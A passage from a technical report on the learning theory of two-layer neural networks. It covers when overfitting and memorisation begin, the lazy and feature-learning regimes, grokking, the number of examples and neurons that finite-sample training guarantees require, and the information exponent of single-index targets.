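$$s\sqrt{\frac nd}=s\sqrt{\alpha m}.$$

For $s=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.3$, this is 1.6 with 100 neurons and 16 with 10,000. Bartlett proved the exact statement in 1996.

The same reasoning gives the time. Each output weight moves at a speed of $\alpha$ times the average, over the training set, of the remaining error times the neuron's output. If the remaining error is all noise, this speed is at most about $\alpha s\sqrt{d/n}$. Dividing the required size by the speed gives

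$$\frac{s\sqrt{n/d}}{\alpha s\sqrt{d/n}}=\frac{n}{\alpha d}=m.$$

The weights have to grow further in a wider network, and they grow more slowly, because each neuron has more noisy labels to correlate with.

When the labels are pure noise, the theory also gives the constant in the growth of the output weights. After a time of order $\sqrt m$, the neurons move like a spin glass, a physics model of disordered magnets, and the output weights grow as $a\approx\tfrac23 s\sqrt{\alpha/m}\;t$ for the activation function above. With $s=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.3$, that is about $0.22\,t/\sqrt m$. The training error hardly changes until $t$ is of order $m$.

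### Why a lazy start skips feature learning

In the lazy regime the output weights start at $a=\gamma_0\sqrt m$, which is already the size needed to fit noise. Fitting the linear part of the target requires $av=1$, where $v$ is the neurons' alignment with $u$. If $a=1$, the neurons must turn all the way to $u$, but an alignment of 0.1 is enough if $a=10$, as with $\gamma_0=1$ and 100 neurons.

The neurons make this small turn in a time of order $1/m$, and then the linear part stops pulling them towards $u$. The cubic part pulls with a strength of only $0.5v^2$, or 0.005, compared with 0.9 for the linear part at the start. Over times of order 1, the input weights move a long way, but at right angles to $u$. The training error falls while the test error stays constant.

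For such a network, the cubic part of the target acts as extra noise. The equations are the same as for training on pure noise with a variance of 0.257, instead of the true noise variance of 0.09. The test error stays at $0.128+0.083\gamma_0^2$, which is 0.21 for $\gamma_0=1$. If $\gamma_0$ is above a threshold (less than about 0.51 in this example), the network fits every label at this stage. If $\gamma_0$ is smaller, the training error levels off above zero, and the output weights then grow to the threshold over a time of order $m$ while the test error rises.

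A lazy start can also make wider networks worse. In Montanari and Urbani's calculations, when the activation and the target have a quadratic part, the final test error rises toward its infinite-width value as the width $m$ grows, and the gap shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. They attribute this to narrower networks ending up with a larger alignment, which lets them learn some of the quadratic part.

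### What has a proof

The theory is a calculation in a Gaussian model, and its large-$m$ limits rely partly on numerical solutions. Montanari and Urbani also prove two results about the original network, without the Gaussian approximation.

One result limits how early overfitting can begin. Gradient flow never increases the training error, so no output weight can ever move faster than a fixed speed. With high probability, $|a_j(t)|\le a_0+a_1t$ for a constant $a_1$ that does not depend on the width. A network with output weights of limited size can only have a limited gap between training and test error, so

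$$R-\hat R_n\;\le\;C\,\frac{(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

This is small as long as $t$ is well below $m^{1/4}$. Making the network 16 times as wide therefore only doubles the guaranteed window, whereas the theory predicts a window 16 times as long.

The bound is loose because it allows for output weights that grow at a speed independent of the width, while in the theory they grow more slowly in wider networks. It also has a constant $C$ that nobody has calculated, so it gives no actual time for a particular network. Still, the speed limit and Bartlett's theorem together prove that a network cannot fit pure noise before a time of order $\sqrt m$.

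The other result shows that the network's alignments, output weights and test error stay close to the solutions of the two infinite-data equations above up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$. The differences shrink nearly as fast as $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt d$. This window grows slowly with width, since doubling it means going from $m$ neurons to $m^8$.

Both theorems assume an activation function with bounded output and slope, which rules out the cubic example. Neither proves that overfitting begins at a time of order $m$, or that the network unlearns its feature.

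Montanari and Urbani tested those predictions in simulations. They trained ordinary two-layer networks by stochastic gradient descent on the single-index data above, with $d=200$, $\alpha=0.3$ and $s=0.3$, and compared the output weights and both errors with the theory's curves. They report that the theory describes real networks well. On pure noise, the curves agreed well in both value and shape. The output weights stayed almost constant until a time that increased with $m$, and the training error began to drop at about the same time. When they plotted $a/\sqrt m$ against $t/m$, the curves for different widths nearly coincided.

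The least certain part is how the last stage unfolds for a network that has first learned the feature. The first correction raises $a$ only from about 1 to a somewhat larger constant by the time $t$ is of order $m$, so $a$ must grow faster after that to reach $\sqrt m$. In the numerical solutions, this growth happens at times of order $m$, but they cover too few widths to show how sudden it is.

### Losing the feature on fresh data

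A network can unlearn a feature without overfitting. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) study networks that receive a fresh batch at every step in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*. For infinitely many neurons, they get the same two equations for $v$ and $a$ as above, except for the speed, but with targets that differ from the activation function.

In the numerical solutions, the alignment $v$ changes quickly and the output weights $a$ change slowly. First $v$ jumps to the value that is best for the current $a$, and then both drift together along a curve. If they drift in one direction, the network keeps the feature, but if they drift in the other, $a$ grows without limit and $v$ shrinks to zero, while their product approaches the value that fits the linear part of the target.

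Assuming the two speeds are well separated, Imai and colleagues prove that the network loses the feature under two conditions. The activation function must have a low-order nonlinear part that does not suit the target, such as a quadratic part with the opposite sign to the target's. The output weights must also start above a threshold. In the quadratic example, $v$ falls as $t^{-1/3}$ and $a$ grows as $t^{1/3}$. Networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons, trained for 10,000 steps on fresh batches of 10,000 examples, also lost alignment gradually as their output weights grew.

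These runs use infinite data and small steps, so the test error cannot rise. It keeps falling, but only to the level of a lazy network. A loss of alignment therefore does not prove that a network is fitting noise. In the finite-data example, gradient flow on infinite data keeps the feature, so noise in the training labels must be what destroys it.

### More neurons or more data?

Montanari and Urbani conclude that larger networks overfit later when $n/(md)$ is fixed, where $n$ is the number of training samples, $m$ the number of neurons and $d$ the input dimension. But if $d$ is also fixed, doubling the neurons means doubling the data, so the delay could come from either.

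The estimate above suggests that the data determine when overfitting begins. The factor $m$ in the answer comes from measuring time on a clock that runs $n/d$ times faster than ordinary gradient flow. Mean-field studies more often speed the flow up by $m$. On that clock, the output weights still need to reach about $s\sqrt{n/d}$ and grow at a speed of about $s\sqrt{d/n}$, so the time is about $n/d$, which does not depend on the width. This ignores constant factors and assumes the network is wide enough to fit its labels.

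Montanari and Urbani also report a calculation that agrees with this estimate. They kept $n/d$ fixed as the width $m$ grew, froze the output weights at 1 and trained on pure noise of variance 1. For one activation function, a very wide network could fit the noise only if $n/d$ was below about 1.18. Below that threshold, the time to fit was proportional to $m$ on their clock. With $n/d$ fixed, that clock no longer compensates for the factor $1/m$ in the network, so on the mean-field clock the time to fit tends to a constant as $m$ grows.

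### When diffusion models start to memorise

Diffusion models show the same pattern on real images. They learn to predict the noise added to an image, and they generate new images by removing noise step by step. A model that fitted its training set perfectly would only reproduce its training images. In the experiments on face photographs by Bonnaire and colleagues, described earlier, models with a larger training set began memorising later but took no longer to generate good faces.

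A generated face counts as memorised if its distance to the nearest training photograph is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The test loss starts to rise somewhat before memorised faces appear, because the model has to overfit for a while before it can reproduce a photograph. With 32,768 training photographs, test loss was still close to training loss after 11 million steps.

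Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width, using networks with 1, 4 and 16 million weights. Each network had twice as many channels (the image counterpart of neurons in a layer) as the one before, and each doubling halved both times:

| Weights | Steps until the faces are good | Steps until memorisation begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 190,000 | about $600n$ |
| 4 million | about 94,000 | about $300n$ |
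| 16 million | about 47,000 | about $150n$ |

For a fixed training set, a wider network memorises in fewer training steps. It also learns sooner by the same factor, so the window for stopping between the two is proportionally the same. At all three widths, memorisation starts before the faces are good only if $n$ is below about 300. Bonnaire and colleagues say that a wider range of sizes is needed to determine how these times depend on the number of weights.

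The explanation uses a random feature model trained on Gaussian data. As in linear regression, the model learns along each direction in weight space at a speed set by an eigenvalue. When there are many more features than examples, and many more examples than dimensions, the eigenvalues that matter split into two groups. The model learns the true distribution along the directions with large eigenvalues, which do not depend on $n$. Fitting individual training examples happens along the directions with small eigenvalues and takes time proportional to $n$. A function that fits every training image exactly is very jagged, and training learns its smooth part first, which is almost the same for any training set.

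In the theory, having more examples than features also prevents memorisation, however long the model trains, although the model still overfits a little. With fewer examples than features, only stopping training early enough prevents memorisation.

### Grokking, where the order is reversed

Some networks fit their training set early but do well on new examples only much later. This effect is called grokking, and *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) credits Power and colleagues with discovering it. A typical task is modular addition, where the network must give the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a prime such as 97. The labels have no noise and all follow a single rule. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) measures the delay as the number of steps between 99% accuracy on the training set and 99% on the test set. Below a critical number of examples, the network never reaches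 99% on the test set, and as $n$ falls towards this number, the training time grows without limit. *Towards Understanding Grokking* identifies the critical number as the least data that can determine the internal representation the network needs. In the modular-addition experiments of *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), networks memorised the training set within about 500 steps almost regardless of its size. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, test accuracy stayed below 50%. Above the critical size, the number of steps needed to generalise fell from 3,500 to 500 as $n$ grew. With enough data the delay disappears, and the run resembles one on fresh data, where there is no training set to memorise.

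The critical number of examples depends on the network. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) finds that wider networks reach near-perfect test accuracy with fewer examples. But very small networks may not grok at all, because they generalise as soon as they fit the training set. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest network that shows a delay between fitting and generalising in all ten runs. Evidence on how this delay depends on $n$ is mixed. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) cites earlier work in which the grokking time fell exponentially as the training set grew, but finds no clear dependence on $n$ for one of its own training methods. The delay also depends on settings other than the data, so delays measured at different values of $n$ are comparable only if those settings are the same. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law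 of Grokking* (2026), halving the step size from 0.002 to 0.001 raised the average grokking time from 840 steps to 1,760.

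## How many examples and neurons do the guarantees require?

Most of the comparisons so far come from experiments, or from calculations in which $n$, $d$ or $m$ tends to infinity. Some theorems also give guarantees for training sets and networks of finite size, and each states a number of examples or neurons that is sufficient. Some of these numbers are modest and others are absurdly large. The theorems guarantee different things, so one that requires fewer examples or neurons isn't necessarily better.

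### Close gradients, and how the error compounds

The finite-data and infinite-data flows differ only in their gradients, so an obvious approach is to prove that the gradients are close. For one fixed setting of $p$ weights this is easy. The empirical gradient is an average of $n$ independent vectors, so it differs from the population gradient by a length of order $\sqrt{p/n}$. But training moves the weights, and where they go depends on the data. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, therefore prove a bound that holds at every setting of the weights inside a ball of radius $r$ at once. If $n$ is at least of order $p\log p$, then with high probability

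$$\sup_{|\theta|\le r}\bigl|\nabla\hat R_n(\theta)-\nabla R(\theta)\bigr|\;\le\;\tau\sqrt{\frac{C\,p\log n}{n}},$$

where $\tau$ measures how much the gradient varies from example to example, and $C$ depends only weakly on $r$, $\tau$ and the accepted chance of failure.

The standard way to prove such a bound is to cover the ball with a fine grid. The number of grid points is exponential in $p$, but the chance of a large error at any one of them falls exponentially with $n$, so slightly more than $p$ examples are enough to keep the error small at all of them. The gradient can't change much between grid points if the loss is smooth, a condition that rules out ReLU because its gradient jumps.

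Close gradients don't keep two flows together for ever. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the weights of the two flows, which start at the same point. Let $g$ be the largest difference between the two gradients in the ball, and let $L$ limit how fast $\nabla R$ changes from one point to another. The distance grows for two reasons. The gradients differ even at the same point, which adds at most $g$, and the flows are no longer at the same point, which adds at most $L\delta$. So

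$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}\le g+L\delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta(t)\le\frac gL\bigl(e^{Lt}-1\bigr).$$

This is Grönwall's inequality. The bound grows as $gt$ at first, then exponentially.

Suppose one neuron has $d=100$ and $L=1$, and $g=\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 examples, $g$ is 0.1, and the bound guarantees that the flows stay within 0.5 of each other until $t=1.8$. With a million examples, the guarantee lasts until $t=3.9$, so a hundred times as much data adds only about two units of time.

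The bound can be far too pessimistic. In the one-weight model from the start of the report, the two gradients differ by 0.1 everywhere and $L=1$, so the bound at $t=5$ is 14.7, while the true distance is 0.099. The loss in that model curves upwards, which pulls the two flows together. If the curvature is at least $c$ in every direction, the distance never exceeds $g/c$, however long training lasts. Near a saddle point, though, the distance does grow exponentially. A flow leaves a saddle along a downhill direction, and any early difference along that direction grows as fast as the flow escapes. Networks often pass near a saddle just before they learn a hidden direction.

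Mei and colleagues apply their result to a single neuron with a smooth, increasing activation function, which learns to predict labels of 0 or 1 under squared loss. This loss is not convex, but with order $d\log d$ examples, the empirical risk has only one minimum in the ball. Gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast from a wide range of starting points, at a rate that does not depend on $n$ or $d$. The minimum lies within order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ of the true weights. Grönwall's inequality bounds the distance between the two flows early in training, and by the end both are near minima that are close to each other, so in this problem they stay close for all time. The condition on $n$ is nearly the best possible, since fewer than $d$ binary labels can't determine $d$ weights.

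For larger networks the theorem is much less useful, because $p$ counts all the weights. The network with 1,000 neurons and 3,072 inputs has about 3 million weights, so $p\log p$ is about 46 million examples, ignoring the constant factor, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training examples.

Mei and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, each minimum of the population risk corresponds to one minimum of the empirical risk, and each saddle to one saddle. The result requires the population risk to curve in every direction at each of these points. A network with spare neurons violates this condition because its minima form continuous lines. Two neurons that point the same way can share a target in any proportion, as in the earlier example with 0.6 and 0.4.

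### Very wide networks

If the network has far more weights than examples, a different kind of theorem applies. It sets no minimum number of examples but requires an enormous number of neurons.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study a ReLU network with the factor $1/\sqrt m$. In their main theorem, the output weights stay fixed at random values of $+1$ or $-1$, and only the input weights train. Let $u$ be the list of the network's predictions on the $n$ training inputs, and $y$ the list of labels. With a loss that sums over the examples instead of averaging, gradient flow gives

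$$\frac{du}{dt}=H(t)\,(y-u),$$

where the entry of $H$ for examples $i$ and $j$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both. If $H$ stayed constant, the training error would fall exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. In the limit of infinite width, this eigenvalue at the start of training, $\lambda_0$, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

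$H$ changes only when neurons switch on or off, and the proof shows that few of them do. While $H$ is close to its starting value, the training error falls exponentially, so each neuron travels only a limited total distance, at most of order $n/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$. A neuron can switch on an example only if it starts within that distance of the switching point. The proof needs the distance to be smaller than about $\lambda_0/n^2$, and the two conditions together give

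$$\frac{n}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}<\frac{\lambda_0}{n^2}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad m>\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4}.$$

E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties*, prove a version in which both layers train and the output weights can start at any size. Their proof requires $m$ to be of order $n^2/\lambda_n^4$, where $\lambda_n$ is the smallest eigenvalue of two kernel matrices whose entries include a factor of $1/n$. That factor accounts for the difference between $n^2$ and $n^6$.

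For $n=200$ the formula gives a startling number. The smallest eigenvalue of such a matrix is never larger than its smallest diagonal entry, so $\lambda_n$ is at most $1/n$. The width must therefore be at least

$$200^2\times200^4=6.4\times10^{13}$$

neurons, before constants, logarithms and a factor for the chance of failure. In fact it's worse than that. The input weights start with length 1, so the diagonal entries of one of the two matrices are only $1/(2dn)$. In 20 dimensions this multiplies the requirement by $40^4$, or about 2.6 million, and raises it to $1.6\times10^{20}$ neurons for 200 examples.

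Ma and colleagues' experiment with the same $n$ and $d$ showed this behaviour with 2,000 neurons, so the theorem's width is sufficient but far larger than necessary. Du and colleagues say they used only the simplest probability bounds and that sharper ones would lower the requirement.

E and colleagues also prove that such a wide network stays close to the random feature model with the same starting weights. If the output weights start at about $1/\sqrt m$, the two models' predictions differ by at most order $1/(\lambda_n\sqrt m)$ on every input and at every time. This bound has no factor $e^{Lt}$ because the training error falls exponentially, so the gradient becomes negligible before the two models can move far apart.

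The price is that the network learns no features. At any time, the random feature model's prediction is its starting function plus a weighted sum of $n$ fixed functions, one for each training input. The labels affect only the weights in that sum. E and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on the error. They consider targets in Barron space, which consists of averages of ReLU neurons with a limited total size $Q$ and includes single neurons. For any training set and any stopping time, there is a target in this class on which the root-mean-square error is at least

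$$\frac{\kappa\,Q}{d\,(n+1)^{1/d}},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. In 20 dimensions, halving this floor takes about a million times as many examples, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. For a suitably regularised network, the corresponding upper bound falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes about four times as many. Early stopping can't help, because the floor holds at every time.

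However, the lower bound is only $0.04\,\kappa Q$ at $n=200$ and $d=20$, well below the upper bound for the regularised network at that size. The theorem therefore shows that random features improve very slowly on the worst targets, but not that they do badly with 200 examples.

E and colleagues also show that gradient descent with early stopping does well on targets that suit the kernel, even when the network is not very wide. Few targets qualify in high dimensions. Bach and Chizat note that in $d$ dimensions the kernel's norm is infinite unless the function has at least $d/2$ derivatives. In 20 dimensions that means ten derivatives, which a single ReLU neuron lacks because it has a kink.

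### Bounds based on the size of the weights

One can also ignore the path of training and bound the generalisation error of a network with small weights. The bound is of order $1/m+1/\sqrt n$, and the exponent of $n$ does not get worse in high dimensions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give a version with explicit constants in *A priori generalization error for two-layer ReLU neural network*.

The guarantees assume that the target $f^*$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and has a finite spectral norm $\gamma$, which is computed from the target's Fourier transform and is large for functions that oscillate quickly. Apart from a constant and a linear part, such a target is an average of infinitely many ReLU neurons. If we pick $m$ of these neurons at random, the squared error of their average is of order $1/m$, like that of a random poll of $m$ people. So at least one network with about $m$ neurons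 has a training error of at most $16\gamma^2/m$. With $\gamma=1$, about 1,600 neurons are enough for an error of 0.01, whatever $n$ and $d$ are.

That network also has weights of limited total size, and the rest of the argument depends on this. As in the earlier estimate of how long fitting noise takes, a network with small weights can't correlate strongly with random labels. Statisticians measure the best correlation that a set of functions can reach with random signs by its Rademacher complexity. For networks whose weights lie within a distance $B$ of their starting values $\theta_0$, the complexity is at most

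$$2\sqrt d\,\bigl(B^2+|\theta_0|^2\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d)}{n}}.$$

The gap between training and test error is at most about twice this, times a factor that depends on the loss. It shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for every network in the set at once, no matter how many neurons they have.

The constants in the bound are large. For $\gamma=1$, the construction allows a $B^2$ of at least 9. Even with starting weights of zero, the bound on the gap is about 2 for $d=20$ and 50,000 examples. A network that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1 on these targets, so the bound is useless here. Lowering it to 0.1 takes about 19 million examples.

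A bigger problem is that the bound covers a network chosen for its small weights. Xu and colleagues choose, among all networks with a training error below some $\epsilon$, the one whose weights are closest to their starting values. Earlier work by E, Ma and Wu added a penalty to the training loss instead. Plain gradient descent is not designed to do either. Good solutions provably exist, but Ma and colleagues call it a major open question whether standard algorithms find them. In their experiments, described earlier, the answer depended on the width.

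Xu and colleagues try to extend their bound to the lazy regime. A linearised network trained by gradient descent does end at the solution closest to its start, so they apply the bound to very wide networks and conclude that these avoid the curse of dimensionality. This step is doubtful because the linearised network also predicts with $n$ functions that are fixed in advance, so E and colleagues' lower bound, which uses essentially the same class of targets, should apply to it. The weights in the construction also move a distance about equal to their initial size, and a linear approximation has no reason to hold that far from the start.

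Gradient flow does find a minimum-norm solution in one case that involves learned features. Bach and Chizat consider classification with the logistic loss, where both layers train and there are infinitely many neurons. If the flow converges in direction, its limit is the classifier with the smallest variation norm among those that separate the classes. This norm adds up the absolute sizes of the neurons and so favours a few large ones. If only the output weights train, the limit minimises the kernel's norm instead, which spreads the function over many neurons. In their experiments with 1,000 neurons, training both layers gave the better test error in higher dimensions. But the theorem takes both $m$ and $t$ to infinity, so it doesn't give a number of neurons that is enough. Bach and Chizat also say that the known estimates of how many neurons are needed to stay near the infinite-width flow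 grow exponentially with $t$, the same problem as with Grönwall's inequality.

### Following the infinite-width flow with finite data

To give a useful number, a proof has to improve on that exponential. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues, 2023) does so for one problem. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the kernel that describes a network in the lazy regime. The paper compares an ordinary network trained on $n$ examples with the flow for infinitely many neurons and infinite data.

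The network is $\frac1m\sum_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree 4. The input weight vectors $w_j$ always have length 1, and the output weights don't train. The inputs are uniform on a sphere. The target is a single-index model without label noise, in which $\varphi$ is an unknown even polynomial of degree 4. Earlier proofs that networks beat kernels on such targets usually altered the algorithm, for example by training the layers in separate stages. This proof uses ordinary gradient flow, apart from the length constraint.

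At the start, each neuron's alignment $v=w_j\cdot u$ with the hidden direction is about $1/\sqrt d$. In the infinite flow, the alignments of nearly all neurons then grow exponentially at the same rate until they are almost of order 1. This takes time of order $\log d$, and the loss barely changes until the end of it. The neurons then settle and the loss falls over a much shorter period.

The proof pairs each real neuron with an imaginary one that starts in the same place but moves according to the infinite flow. Three things separate the pair:

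- The finite width adds an error of order $d/\sqrt m$ per unit of time.
- The finite data adds an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ per unit of time.
- Once the two neurons are apart, the flow itself pushes them further apart.

Grönwall's inequality gives a poor bound only for this last effect. Over a time of order $\log d$, a factor $e^{Kt}$ becomes a power of $d$, with an exponent that nobody has determined and that is probably large. Mahankali and colleagues prove that, during the long first phase, the distance between the paired neurons grows no faster than the alignment does. The alignment grows by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, so the distance grows by at most about that factor.

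A rough count then gives the requirements. The proof needs the average distance to stay below $1/\sqrt d$, so

$$\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{\frac dn}<\frac1{\sqrt d}\;\Rightarrow\;n>d^3,\qquad\qquad \sqrt d\cdot\frac{d}{\sqrt m}<\frac1{\sqrt d}\;\Rightarrow\;m>d^4 .$$

The theorem itself needs slightly more, for example $n=d^{3.1}$ and $m=d^{4.05}$, up to logarithms. If the distance grew at twice the rate of the alignment, the factor would be $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, and the same count would give $n>d^4$. Kernels need about $d^4$ examples on this problem, so the network would then have no advantage over them.

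Mahankali and colleagues also prove the lower bound for kernels. If a method uses a kernel of the inner product $x\cdot x'$ and at most $d^4/(\ln d)^6$ examples, then with probability at least one half its squared error is at least three quarters of the target's degree-4 part.

These bounds separate the network from kernels only when $d$ is very large. At $d=100$, the network's guarantee requires about 1.6 million examples and 126 million neurons, while the lower bound for kernels is about 10,500 examples, because it is divided by $(\ln 100)^6$, which is nearly 10,000. If we ignore the logarithms in the network's bound, the kernels' lower bound exceeds it only when $d$ is above about 500 million.

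The guaranteed error also shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to $1/(\ln\ln d)^2$. For $\ln\ln d$ to reach 10, $d$ would need more than 9,500 digits. Mahankali and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees hold for arbitrarily small error, ReLU activation or fewer than $d^3$ examples. A single neuron can learn some similar targets from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and they also leave open whether close to that many would be enough in their setting.

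### Longer training

The guarantee also ends when the flow reaches its target error, after a time of order $\log d$, so it doesn't show whether the real network stays near the infinite flow afterwards. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) addresses longer times. "Propagation of chaos" means that the neurons of a wide network behave almost like independent draws from the infinite-width distribution.

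Adding random noise to each neuron's movement is another way to control the error over long training times. Mahankali and colleagues cite proofs that, with such noise, the difference between finite-width and infinite-width networks does not grow exponentially with time. They doubt that this helps on their problem, because the noise must be weak for the network to reach a low error, and with weak noise the known guarantees allow a training time exponential in $d$. One of the results they cite also doesn't consider the effect of finite data.

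For times well below $m^{1/4}$, Montanari and Urbani's guarantee bounds only the gap between training and test error, not the distance from gradient flow on infinite data.

### Exact errors at a fixed width

These guarantees are all meant to show that some quantity is small. Han and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, instead calculate how large the training and test errors are. In their setting, $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion while the width and the number of layers stay bounded. They argue that this is closer to practice than infinite width. For example, ResNet-152 has a width of about 2,000 but trains on 1.3 million images with about 150,000 numbers each.

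The data come from a noisy single-index model whose inputs have independent coordinates, which need not be Gaussian. All the layers train by full-batch gradient descent. At each step, the weights in the deeper layers are close to deterministic values that the theory gives, while those in the first layer fluctuate like Gaussian variables. The signals that reach the first hidden layer are approximately Gaussian for a new input, but for a training input they are generally a nonlinear function of Gaussian variables from all the steps so far, because that input has already influenced the weights. This difference causes the generalisation gap, much as the memory term did in Bordelon and colleagues' equations.

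When $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, for example with ten examples per input dimension, the finite-data run keeps a measurable gap between training and test error even for very large $n$. This is consistent with Mei and colleagues' theorem, in which the gradients become close only when $n$ grows faster than $d\log d$.

The theory also gives a way to estimate the test error of gradient descent from the training data, with a few extra calculations at each step. The estimate doesn't require training to converge, or any knowledge of the hidden direction or of $\varphi$. It could help decide when to stop training without setting examples aside, though only for data that fit the single-index model.

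Han and Imaizumi also find that the trained network is itself approximately a noisy single-index function, whose direction is a mixture of the true direction and the starting weights. The theory therefore depends on the particular random starting weights, whereas the infinite-width flow depends only on the distribution they are drawn from.

The table below omits constants and logarithms, except where they are the main point. Here $p$ is the number of weights, $L$ the limit on how fast the gradient changes, $\lambda_n$ the smallest kernel eigenvalue, $\gamma$ the spectral norm and $\epsilon$ the allowed training error.

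| Guarantee | Examples $n$ | Neurons $m$ | Training time covered | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients uniformly close (Mei and colleagues) | $p\log p$, which is $d\log d$ for one neuron | any, but each adds about $d$ to $p$ | about $\frac{1}{2L}\ln(n/p)$ in general, unlimited for one neuron | smooth losses; one increasing neuron for the unlimited case |
| Lazy training (Du and colleagues; E and colleagues) | any number, with no two inputs parallel | $n^2/\lambda_n^4$, at least $n^6$ | unlimited | fits any labels; low test error only for targets that suit the kernel |
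| Small weights (Xu and colleagues) | gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ | $16\gamma^2/\epsilon$ | none, since it covers a chosen solution | finite spectral norm |
| Coupling to the infinite flow (Mahankali and colleagues) | $d^{3.1}$ | $d^{4.05}$ | order $\log d$ | even degree-4 polynomial of one direction, no noise |
| Exact errors at fixed width (Han and Imaizumi) | proportional to $d$ | bounded | any given step | single-index model with noise |

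## Can reusing examples learn what a single pass cannot?

Proving that a network follows the infinite-data flow, as Mahankali and colleagues do, can show only that the network learns what the flow learns. From some starting points, the flow is extremely slow. In those cases, a run that reuses its examples can find the target's hidden direction from far fewer examples than a single pass needs, and it can even be ahead of a fresh-data run after the same number of steps.

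### The flat start

Take a single-index target $y=\varphi(z)$ with $z=u\cdot x$, standard normal inputs and no label noise. A single neuron $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, whose weight vector $w$ has length 1, has to learn the direction $u$. From a random start, its alignment $v=w\cdot u$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$. Weak recovery means the alignment reaches a value, such as 0.1 or 0.5, that does not shrink as $d$ grows. Strong recovery means it approaches 1 (or $-1$, if $\varphi(z)=\varphi(-z)$).

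How hard this is depends on $\varphi$, and the useful way to split $\varphi$ into parts is with Hermite polynomials:

$$H_1=z,\qquad H_2=z^2-1,\qquad H_3=z^3-3z,\qquad H_4=z^4-6z^2+3,\;\dots$$

For a standard normal $z$, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. If they take their inputs from two directions with dot product $v$, the average is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[H_j(w\cdot x)\,H_k(u\cdot x)\bigr]=\begin{cases}k!\,v^k & \text{if } j=k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

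The information exponent of a target $\varphi$ is the lowest degree $k\ge1$ for which $\mathbb E[\varphi(z)H_k(z)]$ is nonzero. It is 1 for ReLU and sigmoid targets and 2 for $z^2$ and $|z|$. The cubic $z^3$ also has exponent 1, because $z^3=H_3+3z$ contains a linear part. Subtracting that part leaves $z^3-3z$, which has exponent 3.

The average match between the neuron's output and the labels therefore begins with a term proportional to $v^k$, and its slope in $v$ is proportional to $v^{k-1}$. For $k=3$ and $d=1{,}000$, the slope at a random start is about 0.001, ignoring constants. Each example pushes the weights towards $u$ by this tiny amount on average, plus a random push of order 1. Over $n$ fresh examples, the average pushes add up to $nv^{k-1}$ and the random ones to about $\sqrt n$. The signal overtakes the noise when

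$$n\,v^{k-1}>\sqrt n\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n>v^{-2(k-1)}=d^{\,k-1}.$$

The formula $d^{k-1}$ gives a million examples for $k=3$ and $d=1{,}000$. It is too low for $k=1$, where noise in the other $d-1$ directions raises the requirement to about $d$. For $k=2$, the alignment grows exponentially from its small start, which multiplies the requirement by $\log d$.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent and proved these rates for a single pass. The algorithm uses one example per step and rescales the weights to length 1 after every step. For $k\ge3$, somewhat more than $d^{k-1}\log^2d$ examples are enough for strong recovery from a random start with $v>0$. With far fewer than $d^{k-1}$ examples, the alignment stays near zero.

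Training uses nearly all of its examples to leave the flat region. Once the alignment has reached a constant, order $d$ more examples take it close to 1, whatever the exponent. In simulations with $d=3{,}000$ and the target $z^3-3z$, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples for runs from a random start. Runs that started at an alignment of 0.5 converged with 1.5 million.

Their lower bound covers only very small steps and weights of fixed length, so it might not apply to ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, closed most of this gap by letting the weights grow freely and allowing steps as large as about $1/\sqrt d$. For two-layer networks with ReLU or similar activations, the loss stays close to its starting value until the number of examples reaches about $d^{\max(k-1,1)}$, up to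 logarithmic factors.

The gradient on one example is a multiple of that example's input, so the weights after $n$ steps are the starting weights plus a weighted sum of $n$ random vectors. If the multipliers were fixed numbers, this would be a random walk with no preferred direction, and its alignment with $u$ would stay near $1/\sqrt d$. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the alignment stays similarly small when the multipliers depend on the data, provided that rare, huge gradients don't dominate. Their theorem assumes a bounded target, which rules out polynomials, and uses the correlation loss $-y\,f(x)$. This is the squared loss without its $f(x)^2$ term, which hardly matters while the network's output is small.

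### What a second step on the same example does

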